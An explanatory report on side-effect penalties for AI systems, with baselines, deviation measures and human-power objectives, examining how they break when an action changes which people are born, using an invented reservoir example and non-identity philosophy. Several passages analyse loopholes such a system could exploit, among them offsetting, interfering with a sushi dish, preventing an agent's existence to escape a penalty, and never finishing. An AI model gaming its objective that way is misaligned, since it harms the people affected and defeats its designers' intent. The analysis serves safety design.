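# Side-effect penalties when an AI system's action changes who exists

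## What does a side-effect penalty compare, and who is in the comparison?

A side-effect penalty is a number that designers subtract from an AI system's reward when the system changes the world in ways its task did not call for. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward usually covers only the task. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room loses nothing by breaking a vase on the way, and a program rewarded only for removing a computer virus loses nothing by deleting files unnecessarily. Both examples appear in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). Designers cannot list every kind of damage in advance, so they look for a general penalty that also covers what they leave out.

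Any such penalty rests on a comparison between two worlds. One is the action world, which results if the system takes the action under assessment. The other is the baseline, usually the world in which the system does nothing. Researchers worked the comparison out with objects in mind: vases, boxes, a dish of sushi. It becomes much harder when the action affects people and also changes which people there will be. Some of them then have a welfare level in one world and none in the other, and it is unclear what to subtract from what. (In what follows, "the system" is the AI that acts, and "agents" are the people or other beings whose welfare the penalty should protect.)

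### The penalised objective

In the version that Krakovna and colleagues give, the system receives at each step

task reward − β × d(state reached, baseline state)

where d, the deviation measure, is a number for how far apart the two states are, and β is a weight that the designer picks. The weight works as an exchange rate. A robot in a hurry saves a moment by walking through the vase, and the penalty should cost it more than that. A robot whose task is an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should be large enough to pay for them. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it, which is why the 2018 paper prefers a penalty to a constraint.

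In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this field, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that a system does nothing if β, the penalty's weight, is too high, and may do serious damage if it is too low. Designers could start with a high weight and lower it until the system does the task. This works only if some range of weights is both safe and useful, and Naiff and Goel are not confident that such a range always exists.

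The basic form is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises negative changes from a do-nothing state, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises the side-effects literature in terms of baselines and penalties for deviating from them. Most of the experiments take place in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which a system moves square by square. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that research on agents built on language models has mostly looked at side effects when testing a model, for instance by checking whether it takes risky actions in an emulated environment.

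### What counts as doing nothing

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the system started. Its weakness is that it also penalizes changes the system didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so a system with this baseline can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. The researchers call this interference.

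The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) uses the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the system has no reason to interfere. But this baseline has a different fault. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the system earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The system can collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

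The stepwise inaction baseline avoids that by branching off later. It is the world in which the system did everything it has done so far and then does nothing at the present step. The system is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But damage can be delayed. If the system drops a vase, the baseline also contains a broken vase by the time the vase hits the pavement, so the penalty misses the damage. The usual remedy is to forecast what happens if the system acts now and what happens if it doesn't, assuming no further action in either case, and compare the forecasts.

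Even that does not catch everything. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a robot that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. After that, the broken vase is the default, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. Under the initial inaction baseline, the vase stays intact, so the robot has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend that baseline for this reason. The penalty can therefore depend on how a designer divides a course of action into steps, and this matters again once births are involved.

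Doing nothing can also be terrible. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car that is about to enter a curve and will crash if it does nothing. But the baseline does not have to be a good world. According to the 2020 paper, its purpose is to filter out outcomes that would have happened anyway, so that the system is not penalized for them.

The choice of baseline can determine whether anyone counts as worse off. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine an autonomous car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its driver, Bob, would need up to ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. He would have been hurt far more severely if the car had done nothing, so he is not worse off than under that baseline. But Bob says he would have found a way to escape unhurt if the car had warned him. If he is right, he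 is worse off than under a baseline in which the car warns him.

Future people add a complication that the vase examples lack, because a snapshot of the starting state contains nobody who is born later. The two inaction baselines include these people as part of a forecast. When a system faces only one decision, at the beginning, these baselines are the same world.

### From vases to people

Once a baseline sets which world to compare with, a deviation measure must specify what to compare. Early measures mostly compared the system's own options, such as how many states it could still reach. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, objected that such measures leave out everyone else, and included other agents' expected future rewards in the system's reward. In one of their simulated kitchens, cooking contaminates the room and the next cook has an allergy. A system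 that considers only what it could do itself in the kitchen afterwards takes one step to clean, and the allergic cook cannot work there at all. A system that considers the next cook's prospects takes two steps to disinfect, and the next cook loses nothing. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, similarly defined side effects for planning systems by their effect on the agency of others.

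A penalty for making agents worse off is then easy to write down. Krakovna and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that many deviation measures share one shape: take some sources of value, work out how much each one drops between the baseline and the present state, and add up a function of the drops. Let the sources of value be agents. Let the function be what they call the truncated difference, which counts drops and ignores rises. The result is

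penalty = Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ(baseline) − vᵢ(action world))

where vᵢ is the welfare of agent i in the world named in the brackets and the sum runs over all agents. A single term of the sum is that agent's shortfall. Someone who would have had 10 and gets 7 has a shortfall of 3; someone who would have had 10 and gets 12 has a shortfall of 0, and the gain of 2 does not cancel anybody else's loss. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use the same truncated difference for one person, averaged over what might have happened to that person under a default action. Neither paper writes out the sum over many people in this form. It is worked out here from the two.

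A penalty that counts individual shortfalls and ignores gains has to compare how each person fares with and without the action, whereas a penalty on the total drop in welfare does not. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is also 80%. But half of the people the second treatment kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without it. The first treatment kills no one. Because the survival rates are the same, finding this difference requires comparing each patient's outcome with and without treatment.

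### Agents who are in only one world

Tracking an agent across the two worlds works only if the agent exists in both. An agent is shared if it exists in both worlds, missing if it exists only in the baseline, and added if it exists only in the action world. A shared agent has a welfare level in each world, so its term can be calculated. A missing or added agent has a welfare level in only one world, so its term is undefined rather than zero, because the subtraction needs two numbers. To get the code to run, a programmer would have to do something such as skip the agent or assign a value to not existing. Either choice is an ethical judgment that better data about the two worlds would not settle.

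Many agents who seem to be missing from the comparison still exist. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, calls a multi-agent system "open" if agents can enter and leave at any time, and notes that virtually all the work it covers assumes a fixed set of agents. Open systems are hard to model, but a resident who leaves town because the water has run low still has a level of welfare wherever she goes. If the designer measures welfare only inside the town, the resident drops out of the sum. The designer can include her by measuring more widely, which may be expensive or intrusive, but it is clear what to measure.

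Death needs more care. *Be Considerate* repeats Stuart Russell's example of a robot that goes out for coffee and kills everyone in the shop who stands between it and the counter. Those customers are in both worlds; in one of them they live less long. If vᵢ stands for the welfare of a whole life, they are shared agents, presumably with very large shortfalls. If a designer takes a reading of welfare some time after the action instead, the dead have no reading, they look like missing agents, and a program that skips missing agents skips the victims. So vᵢ has to cover a whole life, and an agent has to count as being in a world if it lives at any time in that world's history. (None of the papers above lays this down. It follows from applying their formulas to a case where an agent can go missing.)

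Once the comparison includes people who moved away and people who died, it leaves out only those who never exist in one of the two worlds. In that world they have no life to measure, whether lived elsewhere or cut short. The comparison fails completely only for them, and this raises what philosophers call the non-identity problem: a choice can produce people who are badly off without making any of them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed.

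### The reservoir

This report uses an invented case throughout. An AI system manages the reservoir of a small town where Ann and Ben live, and where a child will be born some years later. If the system does nothing, Ann and Ben each have a welfare of 10, and the child, Cy, has 8.

Action D draws the water down for use now. Ann and Ben gain a little, and the child grows up with a depleted supply. The draw-down also disturbs the town's routines enough that a different child, Dee, is born instead of Cy. Naiff and Goel remark that even lifting a finger could, by affecting the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so give the child a different genetic makeup. Action D′ is the same draw-down, except that by luck it does not affect the conception, and Cy is born. Action E is a programme of repairs to the reservoir. It does nothing for Ann and Ben, but it also changes who is born, and the new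 child, Eve, benefits greatly from the repairs.

| Agent | Baseline | D: draw-down, different child | D′: draw-down, same child | E: repairs, different child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Cy | 8 | never exists | 3 | never exists |
| Dee | never exists | 3 | never exists | never exists |
| Eve | never exists | never exists | never exists | 12 |

The figures represent welfare over a whole life, on one scale for everybody, and any life above zero is worth living. The common scale is a generous assumption, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list the lack of one among the limitations of their own method, since different agents may collect very different amounts of reward. The example also assumes the system is certain about who will be born. The system makes only one decision, so the initial and stepwise inaction baselines are the same.

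Ann and Ben are shared agents in every comparison. Cy is missing under both D and E, while Dee is added under D and Eve under E. Under D′ all three people are shared, so every term in the sum has both of its numbers. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a case like D′, in which a technician is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people who would have been born whether or not he had checked the tank.

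D and D′ both give two people 11 and one person 3, and differ only in who the third person is. Under D′, the child, Cy, suffers what Tomlin (2022) calls a harm, meaning that he is worse off than he would otherwise have been. Under D there is instead an "impersonal loss", Tomlin's term for causing someone to exist who has lower wellbeing than another person who would otherwise have existed.

### Three candidate rules

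Nobody seems to have published a side-effect penalty designed for columns D and E. The AI papers supply the formula and the baselines, but none of those described above covers actions that change the list of agents. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to compare outcomes that contain different people, mostly without considering reward functions. Together, the two literatures suggest three ways to complete the sum.

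The narrow restriction compares each agent only with itself, so the penalty covers only shared agents, those who exist in both worlds. The either-world count includes every agent who exists in at least one of the two worlds and gives not existing a set value. The wide restriction lets agents in one world be compared with different agents in the other, either as whole groups or one by one. If they are compared one by one, each agent missing from the action world needs a counterpart there to stand in for it.

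For action D, the narrow restriction excludes both Cy and Dee from the sum. The either-world count includes both and fills each of their empty cells with a number. The one-by-one version of the wide restriction treats Dee as Cy's counterpart and compares her 3 with his 8.

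## How do published penalties treat an agent who is in only one world?

When a designer applies one of the published measures to the reservoir, the score for action D reflects some treatment of Cy and Dee. Usually nobody chose that treatment. It follows from what the measure counts, or from the value a function returns for someone who doesn't exist. All the applications below to agents who may never exist are this report's own.

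### Measures of the system's own abilities

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in their 2018 paper, asks which states of the world the system can still get to:

d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(present state, s))

R is higher the more easily the system can reach state s from the state named first. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, which lowers the average. Attainable utility preservation, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), uses auxiliary reward functions instead of states. It penalises actions that change how well the system could pursue those rewards. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that randomly selected auxiliary rewards were enough to avoid side effects in some simple problems.

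Neither measure has a term for Ann, the omission that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues objected to. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, note that both methods take the system's own perspective and don't measure what humans can do.

For the reservoir, the result depends on how finely the designer describes a state. If a state records the water level and the number of residents but not who they are, D and D′ are the same action and nobody is missing. If a state also records who is alive, the system can reach states that contain Cy in the baseline but not after D, so relative reachability counts those states as lost. The same states are lost under E, so this part of the penalty is the same whether the child born in Cy's place has a welfare of 3 or 12. States that contain Dee have become reachable, but the measure does not count gains.

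Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in both directions, so Dee's arrival could also add to the penalty if one of the auxiliary rewards depends on her. Neither measure counts a person's absence as a loss to that person.

### Rewards that include other agents

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues bring the others in through value functions. A value function V gives, for each state, the total reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards. In their basic set-up the system acts first and alone, and the other agents follow fixed habits once it has finished. The system doesn't know exactly what the others want, so it has a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. At its last step it receives

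α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients": with α₂ = 0 the system ignores everyone else.

This formula also rewards the system for helping. A second version, closer to a side-effect penalty, replaces V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state), so the system loses by worsening an agent's prospects and gains nothing by improving them. The smaller value equals V(starting state) minus the shortfall, and the system can't change V(starting state). Apart from that constant, the second version is the penalty on individual shortfalls from the previous section, with the starting state as its baseline.

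The two formulas can lead to different actions. In one experiment, six agents take turns playing with a doll, and each loses a point for every step it takes. The system plays first and decides where to leave the doll. With the first formula, the system puts the doll close to most of the agents. With the second, the system leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

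All six agents appear whatever the system does. Still, the method might seem able to handle agents who may not exist, because Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the designer need not commit to a number of agents. Each value function could belong to a different agent, all of them could be guesses about a single agent, or one could pool several agents. The 2022 version of the paper even refers to potentially hypothetical agents.

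But P describes what the system doesn't know, and it stays the same whatever the system does. If there is a 50% chance that the next cook has an allergy, the chance is still 50% after the system has cleaned the kitchen. The reservoir example would need a P that depends on the action, with no weight on Dee in the baseline and some weight on her after D. A designer could write such a P, but its probabilities would have to add up to 1. If they were equal for everyone who exists, the first formula would become an average over the population. The baseline average in the town is 9.33. A fourth resident with a welfare of 5 would lower it to 8.25 without affecting anyone else, and the system would lose reward for letting that person be born. The second formula would have a bigger problem, because it compares two states and would use different weights for each.

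A third version numbers the agents and gives each its own caring coefficient. In the experiment, the shortest path to an exit runs through agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. With a coefficient of 0 for agent 2, the system walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the longer path.

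Giving missing and added agents a coefficient of 0 does not implement the narrow restriction, because the formula gives each agent one coefficient for all actions, and whether an agent is shared depends on the action. Cy is missing under D and shared under D′, so he would need a coefficient of 0 for D and 1 for D′.

In an earlier method, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*) estimate another agent's prospects by having the system consider what reward it would get if the two swapped positions. They expect such methods to complement general measures of impact. An agent who never exists has no position for the system to swap into.

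### The score of an absent agent

In the considerate-agent method, a value function must return a number for every state, so Cy's function must return one even for the states of a world in which Cy is never born. The obvious choice is 0, since an agent who never acts collects no rewards. In the gridworlds of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, every step subtracts a point and everyone present ends up below 0, so that choice would have the strange effect of scoring Cy higher in a world where Cy is never born.

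Craft-World, a small board in the style of Minecraft, makes the point with real numbers. Agents collect wood and a hammer, use a key to enter a factory, make a box there and leave. There is only one key. If the first agent walks off with it, the second can't make a box. In one experiment both agents are on the board at the same time, the second follows a fixed routine, and the first, which is the learning system, receives its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's reward at each step. It learns one of three policies, depending on α₂:

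| α₂ | What the system does | System's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds are easy to check. Returning the key costs the system 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so it is worth doing once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting costs the system 8 more points and saves the second agent 8, so it is worth doing once α₂ exceeds 1. (Considerateness can also go too far. When the agents took turns instead, a high enough α₂ led the first to carry extra materials to the factory for the second, at a cost larger than the benefit.)

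Suppose the system could also ensure that the second agent never exists by giving up c points, though Craft-World contains no such action. If an absent agent scores 0, that is better than −123, −33 or −25. With α₂ = 0.5, returning the key is worth −25 + 0.5 × (−33) = −41.5 to the system, while keeping the key and preventing the second agent is worth −24 − c. Prevention therefore scores higher whenever c is less than 17.5. This limit rises as the system gives the second agent more weight, reaching 30.7 at α₂ = 0.9.

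The version that ignores gains is only partly better. If the second agent's prospects are −33 in the starting state and fall to −123 when the system takes the key, the system loses 90 × α₂. If the second agent never exists, its score rises from −33 to 0, and the system loses nothing because gains are ignored. The system therefore has no reason to prevent an agent whom it would have treated well, but if it wants to keep the key, it can escape the whole penalty by preventing the agent who would have needed the key. An added agent scores 0 in the starting state and −33 at the end, so the system loses 33 × α₂ for letting that agent exist, even if the agent makes its box without trouble.

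A designer could fix this example by adding 200 to every agent's total. The second agent would then get 77 without the key and 167 with it, and absence, still scored 0, would be the worst outcome. The change doesn't affect comparisons between outcomes in which the agent exists, so we can't tell from the experiments which scale is right. The zero of a gridworld reward is a programming convenience. In the reservoir table, zero marks the point above which a life is worth living, so scoring an absent person as 0 implies that absence is as good for them as a life at that point. Philosophers dispute whether someone who never exists can have a level of welfare at all.

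Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noticed a closely related fault. The formula adds the other agents' prospects only when the system finishes, so if those prospects are negative, the system can avoid them by never finishing. They prove that the best policy always finishes if three conditions hold: every step gives the system a negative reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the system can always reach an end. Never finishing would then add up to an infinite negative reward. The proof doesn't rule out preventing an agent from existing, since that may take a single step.

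The same paper has two further formulas based on "options", which are skills that an agent can start using only in certain states. The simpler formula rewards the system according to the probability that the next agent can start its option. In the experiment, five agents may need a key to collect a package, and some of them can't enter every room. The system leaves the key where 40% of them can get it when α₂ = 1, and where 80% can when α₂ = 5. When α₂ = 25, it makes an extra effort to leave the key where all of them can get it. An agent who never exists can't start its option, so under this formula its absence gets the worst possible score, the same as being locked out.

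The second options formula multiplies each available option by its value and gives an unavailable one 0. If the values are negative, as they would be wherever each step loses a point, locking an agent out scores better than letting it in, and the agent's absence becomes the best outcome instead of the worst.

### Harm to a single user

The measure by Richens and colleagues is the truncated difference for one person. Once the outcome is known, it reads:

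harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(default, x, y\*) − U(action, x, y))

Here y is what happened after the action, y\* is what might have happened under a default action, and P(y\*) is the probability of y\* given what did happen. The context x covers everything relevant that the action can't influence. U is the utility of the person affected, whom the paper calls the user. The system maximises U − λ × harm, so with a positive λ it accepts a unit of harm only in return for 1 + λ units of benefit.

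An example shows why comparing with the default is useful. Alice has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that only maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a possible loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that simply penalises variable returns never makes the clever trade and would rather reduce or cancel the investment, because it treats every market swing as if it had caused it. The clever trade does no harm compared with the default of leaving the investment alone, because Alice is $10 better off in every case.

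The calculation assumes that the person in Alice's role has a utility in both worlds. U is a function of actions, contexts and outcomes, and it always gives the same person's utility. This works for D′, where the harm is 8 − 3 = 5 if the user is Cy. For D, the formula lacks a number whichever child is the user, because Cy has no outcome under the action and Dee has none under the default.

A designer could add "never exists" to the list of outcomes and give it a utility. The paper's medical example gives recovery a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, which makes 0 look like a natural choice for never existing. With that choice, preventing the conception of someone who would have recovered counts as a harm of 1, the same as killing a patient who would have recovered. Richens and colleagues also prove that an action's expected utility exceeds that of the default by its expected benefit minus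 its expected harm. That equation can't be evaluated for D until someone assigns a utility to never existing.

### Comparing kinds instead of individuals

A measure that doesn't track individuals avoids these gaps. Turner and colleagues later tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a more complicated test environment by Wainwright and Eckersley. SafeLife scores side effects with an earth-mover distance, which compares kinds of objects rather than individuals. The earth-mover distance between two heaps of earth is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. If a tree disappears from one square of a board and a tree appears two squares away, the distance is one tree times two squares, whether or not it is the same tree.

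An earth-mover distance compares welfare levels without tracking who has them, so it doesn't treat an agent who is in only one world as missing. In the reservoir example, each resident is a point on a line, positioned by welfare. The baseline has residents at 8, 10 and 10, and D has residents at 3, 11 and 11, so the least work needed to turn one into the other is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. D′ gives the same three numbers and therefore also 7. The distance treats the two draw-downs alike, although D′ makes Cy worse off and D makes nobody worse off.

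It also penalises improvement. Action E gives 10, 10 and 12, which is 4 units of work away from the baseline, so the system is penalised for the repairs even though they leave the town with a happier child. A designer could try to count only movement towards lower welfare, but that would not handle cases where the two worlds hold different numbers of people, because the basic distance needs equal amounts of earth on both sides. If the action leads to an extra birth, the new resident has no counterpart in the baseline. The designer then has to set a penalty for earth that appears or vanishes, which means giving an absent person a number after all.

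### Adding a human to an aggregate

The last measure is an objective for the system to maximise. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should increase people's power to attain their goals, whatever those goals may be, and their 2026 paper derives a similar measure from axioms. For each possible goal, the system estimates how likely a human is to attain it, with a discount for delay. It combines these estimates into the human's individual power I, measured in bits. Someone who can choose between k goals and attain any of them for certain has log₂ k bits, so one bit is a single reliable choice between two things. Aggregate power at a given time is

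P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum runs over all humans and ξ sets how strongly the measure favours the least powerful. (This P has nothing to do with the probabilities above.) Each human adds a term to the sum that shrinks as the human gains power. A smaller sum means a higher P.

Both papers use a fixed set of humans. The table shows what happens with ξ = 1 if a designer instead lets the set vary with the state of the world, so that the sum includes only the humans who exist in that state.

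| Humans in the sum | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| two with 1 bit each | 1 | 0 |
| three with 1 bit each | 1.5 | −0.58 |
| two with 1 bit, one with 10 bits | 1.001 | −0.001 |
| two with 1 bit, one with 0 bits | 2 | −1 |
| one with 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding a third human who is exactly as powerful as the other two lowers P from 0 to about −0.58. Adding one with a reliable choice among 1,024 goals still lowers it slightly. One of the axioms in the 2026 paper requires that adding an all-powerful human leave P unchanged, so adding a human with any finite amount of power lowers it. Heitzig and Potham adopt this axiom because their main worry is disempowerment, and they don't want the most powerful to carry much weight.

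An absent human adds 0 to the sum, and so would a human with infinite power, so when the set of humans varies, the measure gives both the same value. In the fourth row, a third human has no power at all. If the system helped that person, P would rise towards 0 but never reach it, whereas if it brought about a world without them, P would be 0 at once.

The effect of a death on P depends on whether the set of humans is fixed. If two humans have 1 bit each and one dies, P falls from 0 to −0.58 when the dead human stays in the sum with 0 bits, but rises from 0 to 1 when the dead human drops out. The fixed set supports one of the measure's main protections. With ξ = 1 and two people starting at one bit each, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking away the other's last bit. With a varying set, the system could avoid this penalty by removing the person along with the bit.

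Keeping the set fixed is therefore a sensible choice for people who are already alive. Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version on a small board with one robot and one human, where nobody could enter or leave the set. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way. Once births depend on the action, though, the designer has to decide whether the fixed set includes people who may never be born. If it does, and someone who is never born has 0 bits, the lowest value that the 2026 version allows, then a third human who is born with 1 bit raises P from −1 to −0.58. With a varying set, the same birth lowers P from 0 to −0.58. Whether a birth counts for or against the system therefore depends on who is in the set, which the designer must specify separately from the formula.

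The measure is also anonymous, meaning that P depends only on how much power people have, not on who has it. Exactly one of the three possible children is born in each world, and when all three are in the fixed set, the other two count as powerless. D and D′ then score the same as long as Dee has as much power under D as Cy has under D′. The measure agrees with the earth-mover distance here, for the same reason.

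Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that issues of population ethics might arise in very large contexts, and in 2026 that they are likely to. They could arise under a variant in the appendix to the 2026 paper, which would permit an action only if long-term aggregate power is expected to be at least what it would be if the present generation's level continued forever. With a varying set, if a town's population doubles while every resident keeps the same power, the sum also doubles and P falls by one bit. With ξ = 1, every resident would need an extra bit to offset this, which means a reliable choice among twice as many goals. A system that couldn't provide this would have to keep the town from growing.

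## How soon do the two worlds hold different people?

In the reservoir example, action D changes a single birth. A system that manages a real reservoir acts every day for years, while the townspeople keep having children. How many of those children exist in both worlds depends on how easily an action changes who is born and how fast the change spreads from one family to the next.

### Why a few seconds matter

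A child grows from one egg cell and one of millions of sperm cells. If the parents conceive a few seconds later, a different sperm cell almost certainly reaches the egg, and the child has different genes. Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, holds that the slightest difference in the conditions of conception can produce a different person, and he calls this precariousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that our existence is precarious with respect to what our remoter ancestors did as well as what our parents did.

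Some people doubt that a few seconds and some different genes make a different person, so Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, defends the more cautious claim that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did. He claims only that this is in fact true, not that it is necessarily true, so people with rival theories of identity can agree on it. On one theory, you could only have grown from the two cells you did grow from. On another, you could have had different parents, provided their child was sufficiently like you. Parfit illustrates the second theory with a child who writes *The Republic* but is born to an ancient Greek couple other than Plato's parents. Even people who would call that child Plato admit that this would not in fact have happened.

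The reverse claim, that the same two cells would give the same person whatever else happened, is more controversial. According to *Persons in Prospect*, philosophers dispute it. The example of Action D′ relies on this claim, since it treats Cy with a full reservoir and Cy with a depleted one as the same person.

### Is a different child a different person?

Wolf (2009) argues in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* that genes don't determine who someone is. If gene therapy changed the DNA in all of a patient's cells and nothing else, he says, nobody would say that a different person had left the hospital. He then imagines a child born to your parents on your birthday who looks and acts exactly like you, but whose genes differ in a way that only a test could detect. He sees no reason to call that child someone other than you.

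These cases show that a genetic difference isn't always enough to make someone a different person. They show less about ordinary conceptions, where a different sperm cell usually produces a child with a different face and often a different sex.

Wolf's other argument goes further, holding that identity across possible worlds is vague and that the purpose at hand determines which differences matter. If a will leaves money to "John and Mitzi's fourth child", it makes no difference whether they conceive that child today or in two months. When the question is who has a moral complaint against us, Wolf would use moral theory to choose how to describe people, and he chooses a description under which the people in either outcome count as the same. He concludes only that Parfit's claim is false in a significant sense of identity, and that this sense is often the relevant one.

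Parfit had already rejected a related view. He was the second of three children, and he thought the view implied that if his mother had conceived no child when she conceived him, he would have been his own younger sister. Wolf replies that his own version does not imply this, because being the second child is only one aspect of who Parfit is and matters only in some contexts.

Any program that compares two forecasts person by person needs a rule for matching the records in one to the records in the other, and for a programmer the dispute is about which rule to use. Cy and Dee are two people if the rule uses the moment of conception, but one person with a shortfall of 5 if it uses "the next child born in the town". Wolf chooses his description to fit a moral view he already holds, that it shouldn't matter which people our choices bring about. A designer who copies him therefore builds that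 view into the matching rule, where a later reader of the code may not look for it. From here on, "a different person" means a person from a different conception.

### From one family to the whole town

In 1974 a miners' strike in Britain caused television to close down an hour early. Parfit observes that this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The strike could do this just by changing when people went to bed, without changing anyone's decision about having a child.

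A change then spreads in two ways. One is descent. If Dee has children, none of them can exist in a world without her. Descent alone spreads the change slowly. Suppose one birth differs, everyone in the new line has two children with a partner from outside it, and a generation takes 30 years. In a town with 10,000 births per generation, the line would need 14 generations, or 420 years, to include every birth.

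The other way is disturbance, which is much faster. Dee cries at different hours from Cy, so her parents sleep at different times and conceive her brother at a different moment. The neighbours hear her too, and later she sits next to someone at school who would otherwise have sat next to someone else. A large policy disturbs everybody from the start, and over time people also marry different partners. Parfit says the share of people who owe their existence to the choice grows like ripples in a pool. He thinks it plausible that after one or two centuries nobody in the community would have been born whichever choice was made. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

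Jörg Tremmel argued in 2018 that climate policy has too small an effect on who is born to matter. Countless things influence who has children with whom, including dating apps and the closing times of bars, and he reasoned that as the number of influences grows towards infinity, the influence of each one shrinks towards zero. A reply in the climate-ethics literature uses gravity as a counterexample. Every particle with mass pulls on every other, yet a massive body nearby still has a large effect. Births also differ from forces, which add up. No policy contributes its own separate batch of people, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the future population is due to bar closing times.

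How a policy changes the population depends on the alternative it is compared with. Compared with no further action on emissions, a policy that limits global warming to 1.5°C changes where people work, how they travel and whom they meet, and before long entirely different people are born. Compared with a policy that aims for 2°C, it makes a smaller but still marked difference, because the stricter target requires net zero emissions by about 2050 instead of 2070. If a few seconds are enough to change who is conceived, the choice of alternative probably affects how quickly the two populations diverge more than whether they eventually do.

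### The baseline decides who is shared

A side-effect penalty makes the same kind of comparison, with the baseline as the alternative. Suppose the designer of the reservoir system replaces the do-nothing baseline with a gentler draw-down that disturbs the town's routines in exactly the same way. Dee is then born in the baseline too, with a welfare of, say, 6, which makes her a shared agent with a shortfall of 3. Action D has not changed, but it now leaves someone worse off than in the baseline.

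The two inaction baselines also contain different people once the system has been running for a while. After 20 years of operation, the initial inaction baseline, in which the system never acted, may contain none of the town's residents under 20, while the stepwise inaction baseline contains everyone alive today. The initial baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues preferred, therefore has a drawback for measuring effects on people. The longer the system runs, the fewer living people also exist in that baseline and can be compared across the two worlds.

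If chance partly determines which sperm cell reaches the egg, two runs of the same do-nothing forecast will contain different children, and the system will seem to have changed who exists even when it does nothing. A designer can prevent this in a simulation by using the same random draws in both worlds for every event the action does not affect.

### A simple model

Nobody can measure how fast the two populations diverge, because only one of them ever exists, but a model can show what the speed depends on. The model and its figures were worked out for this report, not taken from a source. The model assumes that everyone lives exactly 80 years, that births are steady so that ages are evenly spread, and that nobody moves in or out. It also assumes that every birth after the action produces a different person in each world, which ignores children already in the womb.

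After t years, the shared people still alive are those older than t. Their share of the living population is

s(t) = 1 − t/80

until t reaches 80, and zero from then on. The share falls in a straight line: three quarters after 20 years, half after 40, nobody after 80.

The assumption about births is the strongest one, because it means the disturbance reaches every couple at once. The second column of figures shows the result if the proportion of births that differ instead rises evenly from zero to 100% over a century.

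| Years after the action | Shared, if all births differ at once | Shared, if differences spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 97.5% |
| 40 | 50% | 90% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |
| 120 | 0% | 22.5% |
| 160 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 180 | 0% | 0% |

Slower spreading makes a large difference in the first few decades. At year 40, the two worlds share nine in ten residents instead of five in ten. The shared fraction still falls to zero 80 years after the last birth common to both worlds. Parfit's figure of one or two centuries would put that birth between 20 and 120 years after the action.

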